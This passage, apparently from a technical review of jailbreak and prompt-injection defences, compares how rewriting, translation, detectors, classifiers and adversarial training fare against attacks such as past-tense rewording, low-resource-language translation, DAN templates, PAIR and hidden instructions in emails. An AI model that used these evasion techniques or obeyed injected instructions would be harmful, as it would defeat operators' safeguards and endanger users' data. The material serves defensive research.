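SemanticSmooth's past-tense operation didn't backfire in Ji and colleagues' tests, despite the apparent risk. One likely reason is that it changes only the verbs, so an instruction becomes a report ("Developed an algorithm") instead of a question about history. A more capable rewriter might choose the historical question because it sounds more natural. Ji and colleagues don't report results for plain harmful requests, where a backfire would be easiest to see because models refuse most of them.

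A rewriter could instead change past-tense prompts to the present. In Said and Sani's tests with paired English prompts, 16.7% of GPT-5.1's answers were safe in the past tense and 61.7% in the present, so a perfect conversion might raise the safe share by 45 percentage points. Converting to the future tense is less dependable. It was the safest tense in Said and Sani's tests, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GPT-4o answered far more requests in the future tense than direct ones.

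Rewriting prompts in the present tense would also distort honest questions about history. A student who asks how smugglers got alcohol past the police during Prohibition would seem to want advice on smuggling it today. The system could use the present-tense version only to decide whether to refuse, then answer the original, as backtranslation does. The student would then get an answer about the right period, unless the system refused because of the rewrite.

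Developers can also fix the weakness in the model itself. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. However, the model also refused 22% of harmless but sensitive requests, up from 3%. With 2% refusals in the mixture, the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still succeeded 24% of the time.

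### Translating out of English and into it

Translation has a similar weakness that varies by language. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English but nearly half in some of these languages. An attacker who could try several of them succeeded with about 79% of the requests. For languages with more training data, success rates stayed below 15%.

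A defence that translated prompts into Zulu would thus have helped the attacker. Ji and colleagues avoided most of this risk by choosing French, which has plenty of training data. Even so, translation was the weakest of their seven operations against PAIR on Llama 2, with 63.3% of attacks still succeeding.

Some later models have largely closed this gap. Luo and Han compared MultiJail, an attack that translates requests into several languages, with repeating the plain request the same number of times. On Llama 3, MultiJail succeeded 88% of the time and the plain request 26%. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, MultiJail never succeeded, while the plain request succeeded 8% and 6% of the time, respectively.

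The improvement isn't uniform. Said and Sani had native speakers write their requests in Hausa, and the effect of the language varied by model. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | English, present | Hausa, present | English, past | Hausa, past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.0% | 48.3% | 15.0% | 21.7% |

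Translating Hausa prompts into English would probably make GPT-5.1 safer against present-tense requests. It would do little against past-tense requests, which succeed in either language. It might make the other two models slightly less safe. Each figure comes from only 60 prompts, so differences of less than about 15 points could be chance.

Said and Sani attribute Claude's higher figures in Hausa to refusals caused by uncertainty. If they are right, Hausa speakers with harmless requests probably meet more refusals too, and translation into English could help them while weakening the defence. Their test contained no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether this happens. Translation would also expose those users to the translator's mistakes.

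### Removing the warning signs

Rewriting can also help an attacker by removing the clues that make a prompt look like an attack. Well-known role-play templates have become such a clue. Luo and Han gave DAN and two similar templates five tries per request. On Vicuna, the templates succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 58% for the plain request. On GPT-4o, the templates never succeeded, while the plain request succeeded 7% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 4, the templates succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 5% for the plain request.

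Removing the role-play would therefore make Vicuna safer but might make the newer models slightly less safe, because on those models the plain request succeeds more often than the template. The difference is only a few requests in a hundred, but it means that a summary can remove an attacker's story as intended and still make the attack more likely to succeed.

Individual words can be warning signs too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found past-tense attacks less effective for topics such as harassment and disinformation, probably because telling words remain in the question. Synonym replacement and paraphrase can remove such words. Vicuna's synonym version of the dead businessman story changed "poisoned" to "administered a toxic substance to". This made no difference for Vicuna, which had already answered the original prompt, but a model that refuses because of the word "poisoned" might answer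 the rewritten one.

A rewriter might even make an attack work by clarifying instructions that the target model couldn't follow. Huang and colleagues found that some smaller models resisted complex jailbreaks because they lost track of the instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. A clearer summary could remove this protection, particularly if a more capable model wrote it. If most of the rewritten copies then produced harmful answers, the vote would select a harmful answer.

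## How far should a deployed system rely on rewriting?

Most of the results so far come from transfer attacks, but an operator has to expect that some attackers will know about the defence and test prompts against it. Ji and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks, PAIR and PromptRS, directly on the defended models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. Erase-and-check is the detector that repeats its check on shortened versions of the prompt.

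| Defence | Vicuna, PAIR | Vicuna, PromptRS | Llama 2, PAIR | Llama 2, PromptRS | GPT-3.5, PAIR | GPT-3.5, PromptRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 94.0 | 19.3 | 32.7 | 57.3 | 85.3 |
| One paraphrase | 65.3 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 45.3 | 31.3 |
| Uniform sampling | 58.7 | 51.3 | 8.7 | 18.0 | 42.0 | 28.0 |
| Summary | 41.3 | 26.7 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 28.0 | 12.7 |
| Policy sampling | 36.0 | 22.7 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 10.7 |
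| Erase-and-check | 28.7 | 18.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 19.3 | 9.3 |

On Vicuna, sampling rewrites from a trained policy halved the PAIR attack's success rate, while sampling them uniformly cut it by about a fifth. Summarising every copy needs no trained network and came within six points of the policy in every column.

Erase-and-check let through fewer attacks than policy sampling in all six comparisons. On Vicuna, it also had a much lower AlpacaEval score, 62.8% against 84.4%. On GPT-3.5, the scores were almost equal (86.5% and 87.3%), though erase-and-check scored four or five points lower on the other three harmless tests. The case for rewriting over detection was therefore much weaker on GPT-3.5, the better model.

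The Llama 2 columns are hard to compare across the two tests. With no defence, an adaptive attack and a transfer attack are the same, yet PAIR succeeded against undefended Llama 2 83.3% of the time in the transfer test and 19.3% in the adaptive test. The tests probably used different attack settings or different selections of prompts. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the prompts from the transfer test, so it makes sense to take the higher of the two rates for policy sampling.

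| Target model | PAIR, transfer | PAIR, adaptive | PromptRS, transfer | PromptRS, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 22.0% | 36.0% | 28.7% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 | 27.3% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 22.0% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

On this reading, PAIR succeeds at least 22% of the time against every model. The true worst-case rate is probably higher, because an adaptive attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* compared adaptive and transfer attacks across 24 combinations of attack and defence, and the adaptive attack did worse in eight. The report suggests that some defences may give the attacker's search noisy feedback without making the model any safer. Ten random rewrites and a vote could easily have that effect on PAIR or PromptRS.

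These tests exclude GCG because it needs gradients, but a suffix attack can work without them. PromptRS finds its suffixes by random search and succeeded 22.7% of the time on Vicuna, although its readable template may account for most of that success.

Jain and colleagues found that they could steer the output of a paraphraser whose weights they knew. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who doesn't know the paraphraser or its instructions. SemanticSmooth uses the target model as its own rewriter, so anyone attacking an open-weight model protected this way has the rewriter's weights too. A separate, private rewriter would remove that advantage.

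Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested paraphrasing against attackers with full knowledge of the system. The attackers targeted agents, which are models that use tools such as email, by hiding instructions in text that the agents would read. Adversarial strings made without regard to the paraphraser succeeded 53% of the time on a Vicuna-7B agent and 8% on a Llama 3 8B agent, but these rates rose to 79% and 54% when the strings were made with the paraphraser in mind. All eight defences in the study, including detectors and extra training, let through more than half of the adaptive attacks, so the weakness isn't limited to rewriting.

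Few real attackers have that much access, but fluent attacks such as adaptive PAIR don't need it, and they nearly always get past a single paraphrase on Vicuna and Llama 3.

### What an independent benchmark found

The 2026 audit found no clear benefit from semantic smoothing, but in *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that semantic smoothing and paraphrase were among the strongest defences they tested, using 49 models and 19 attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum score of 10, and they used Llama-3.1-8B both to write attack prompts and to run the defences.

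A rewriter that small may lose more of an attacker's story, which could help explain the disagreement. The attacks also differed, since the audit used mostly public jailbreaks and the benchmark included many automated ones.

The benefit of rewriting prompts depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues report that the defences typically cut attack success by a third to a half. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had success rates below 3% with no defence, so a cut of that size would lower them by at most 1.5 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B, which started above 20%, the reduction would be about seven to ten points. However, semantic smoothing used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, and some of the defences lowered answer quality by up to 25%. Shen and colleagues consider a single paraphrase a practical compromise.

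The package's semantic smoothing differs from the original in ways that could affect such results. Floyed's code makes three copies by default instead of ten and leaves out the markdown operation, one of the two that worked best against PAIR. It decides each vote by searching the answer for stock phrases, and it counts any answer containing "As an" as a refusal. It would therefore count a harmful answer that begins "As an experienced chemist" as a refusal, and could return that answer to the attacker.

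Operators who process several copies together to save time face a further problem. All the copies in a batch share one message object, so the last rewrite overwrites the others and the model answers the same text several times. If the benchmark used this code with its default settings, it tested a rather different defence from the one in Ji and colleagues' paper.

The package can also serve a defended model to users. This makes deployment easier, but it isn't evidence that any product relies on rewriting.

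### Rewriting only the prompts that look suspicious

An operator can avoid much of the damage that rewriting does to honest requests by running a detector first and rewriting only the prompts it flags, as Jain and colleagues proposed.

Suppose the detector flags a share $f$ of harmless prompts and rewriting spoils a share $s$ of those. The share of all harmless prompts spoiled is then $f s$. If 5% are flagged and rewriting spoils one in ten, the loss is

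$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005,$$

or 0.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 10% if the system rewrites everything. The saving in running time is similar, since 95% of honest users skip the rewrite.

The price is that attacks the detector misses reach the model unchanged. If the detector catches a share $d$ of attacks, and attacks succeed at rate $a_0$ without rewriting and $a_r$ with it, the overall success rate is

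$$d\,a_r + (1-d)\,a_0.$$

The next table shows this calculation for a detector that catches 80% of PAIR prompts, using Ji and colleagues' transfer results for Vicuna with no defence (93.7%) and with summary (26.7%). The calculation assumes that the prompts the detector misses are as easy to disarm as those it catches.

| What the system does | Harmless prompts spoiled or refused | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|
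| Rewrites every prompt | 10% | 27% |
| Rewrites flagged prompts | 0.5% | 40% |
| Refuses flagged prompts | 5% | 19% |

Rewriting flagged prompts, rather than refusing them, is far less disruptive to honest users but lets through twice as many attacks. Rewriting suits a detector that often raises false alarms. If the detector is very accurate, refusing is better because it would wrongly block few honest users.

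The 0.5% loss is probably too low. The honest prompts that a detector flags are likely to be unusual, perhaps containing code, alarming words or several languages, and a rewriter is also likely to damage such prompts. If rewriting spoiled three in ten of these flagged prompts, the loss would be 1.5%.

Jain and colleagues considered a perplexity filter. The stricter version, which checks a prompt in short stretches, flagged from about 2% of ordinary instructions when ChatGLM measured the perplexity to 16% when Guanaco did. When they attacked the filter directly, suffixes fluent enough to pass it reliably no longer worked as jailbreaks, and in the attacks that still worked, at most about a third of the suffixes passed. The filter did well against GCG, but a system meant to stop fluent attacks needs a detector trained to recognise them.

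### Combining rewriting with other defences

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 28 single and combined defences by asking a model whether it would refuse each request and recording the probability of a refusal. Safety reminders and extra training made the model more likely to refuse all requests, including harmless ones. Rewriting, which the paper calls query refactoring, widened the gap in refusal probability between harmful and harmless requests. This suggested that the two kinds of defence might complement each other.

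The tests mainly used LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. In the rewriting method shown below, the model first states the intention behind the request, then answers the request using that statement as a hint. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version on two sets of requests.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
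|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Stating the intention | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Safety reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Intention and reminder | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |
| Two kinds of rewriting | 9% | 97% | 20% | 98% |
| Example refusals and extra training | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |

Adding a second kind of rewriting had almost no effect, but adding a reminder helped a lot on MM-SafetyBench. With both defences, the model refused 36% of harmful requests, compared with the roughly 18% expected if they had worked independently. One explanation is that stating the intention makes the harm easier to recognise, and the reminder gives the model an instruction for handling it.

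The gain was smaller on the 13-billion-parameter version, where the combination refused 27% of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench, about the rate expected if the defences acted independently. On MOSSBench, it refused 49%, compared with 47% for the reminder alone.

These tests are quite different from SemanticSmooth because the model still sees the original request and much of the harmful content is in the images. Long and colleagues also tested a summarising rewrite on Llama-3.1-8B with text alone, and the gap widened there too. But those prompts were plain requests, and the test relied on what the model said it would do. Across defences on LLaVA, stated refusals correlated only moderately (0.59) with actual ones.

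### Cleaning the text that an agent reads

An agent may come across instructions that its user never gave, hidden in an email, a web page or a file. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. For example, a hidden instruction might tell an email assistant to forward the user's passport number. Refusal training is poorly suited to this attack because sending an email is a normal task for an assistant.

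The rewriter's task is more clearly defined for an email than for a user's prompt. In an email, it can usually delete any instruction addressed to the assistant and keep only the facts, whereas in a prompt it must keep the user's instruction and remove the attack.

A paraphrase doesn't do this, since it rewords the hidden instruction along with everything else. In Google's tests on Gemini 2.0, three kinds of attack that weren't adapted to the defence still succeeded 53.0%, 17.6% and 77.4% of the time after paraphrasing, compared with at least 96.8% for each with no defence. Zhan and colleagues' attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Vicuna after paraphrasing, close to the 56% for a plain hidden instruction with no defence. Paraphrasing removed the benefit of the adversarial string but left the instruction, just as it returned Jain and colleagues' GCG prompts to roughly the success rate of plain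 requests.

Several newer systems try to delete the instruction itself. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a model to mark each token that belongs to an instruction aimed at an AI system, then removed the marked tokens. Training needed only ordinary examples of instructions, not examples of attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, attack success fell from 34% to 3%, and the agent performed its tasks no worse.

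Other systems use a language model as the cleaner, with differing instructions about what it may keep. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the cleaner receives the user's task and must remove only injected requests unrelated to it. In *CausalArmor* (2026), it must remove all instructions and commands meant to override the user's request, and keep only facts relevant to that request. CausalArmor's stricter rule leaves less text for an attacker to exploit, but risks discarding something the agent needs later. Both rules would need care with a document such as a software installation guide, where the user may want the agent to follow the instructions.

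A language model that cleans hostile text also has to read it, so an attacker could write instructions aimed at the cleaner. *SPILLWAY* (2026) avoids this by using fixed rules, which remove text that imitates a new message from the user or the operator, text that tells the agent how to do its task, and claims that a payee's bank details have changed. One rule matches the template that the test benchmark uses to mark its injections, so good results on that benchmark may not carry over to attackers who write differently. The system also separately limits what the agent can do, which can stop a harmful action even when the cleaning fails.

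Code needs a further safeguard because a small edit can break a program. *CodeSentinel* (2026) changes only the copy that the model reads, not the real files. In its stricter mode, it rechecks the cleaned code and rejects any edit that breaks the syntax, but it doesn't guarantee that the code still means the same thing. Its F1 score for finding the manipulated parts, which penalises both misses and false alarms, averaged 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. It would therefore miss some manipulated code, which would still reach the model.

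In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on longer tasks in which the agent runs commands on a computer. With no defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. They then tried five defences, including paraphrasing what the agent read, and found that none was robust on its own. On a subset where attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time, safety classifiers built for chat lowered the rate only to about 44%. Adding security instructions to the agent's prompt lowered it to 14.3%, though some models became noticeably worse at their tasks.

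### Training and classifiers as alternatives

According to Google's report, the company tested paraphrasing and seven other defences on Gemini 2.0, then built a defence into Gemini 2.5 by training it on examples of successful injections paired with the correct behaviour. The table compares adaptive attacks on the two models. Beam Search adds random tokens to an instruction, while Actor-Critic and TAP use one model to write readable attacks on another.

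| Attack | Email task, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar task, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the attack that depends on meaningless tokens but did much less against the readable ones. Rewriting is also more effective against meaningless tokens than against readable attacks. A model with good adversarial training may therefore gain little from a paraphraser, since it already resists the attacks that paraphrasing stops best.

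Unlike rewriting, training the model to resist attacks leaves honest users' words unchanged, and the Gemini report found that it caused no unacceptable loss of general ability. But only someone who controls the weights can train a model. An operator who rents one can still add a rewriter or a warning. On the calendar task, a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning would hinder a user who wants the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent.

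The report also shows that testing with transferred attacks can be misleading, even when the defence is training. A set of 1,799 prompts built to attack Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on the new one. Without the adaptive tests, Google would have concluded that the new model was much safer than it was.

Classifiers have the better record against jailbreaks in chat. In Luo and Han's tests, they did far better than changes to the prompt, although none of those changes was a rewrite. An output classifier also has an advantage over a rewriter because it checks the answer the user would receive, which doesn't require working out which parts of the prompt matter. It can still miss harmful content, and attackers can adapt to it too.

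An operator whose model already refuses most jailbreaks, and who has a good classifier, has little reason to rewrite every prompt. Rewriting is easier to justify when the classifier flags a prompt as possibly harmful, but with too little confidence to refuse it. Even then, using the rewrite only to decide whether to answer the original prompt, as backtranslation does, would keep honest users from getting an answer to a question they didn't ask.
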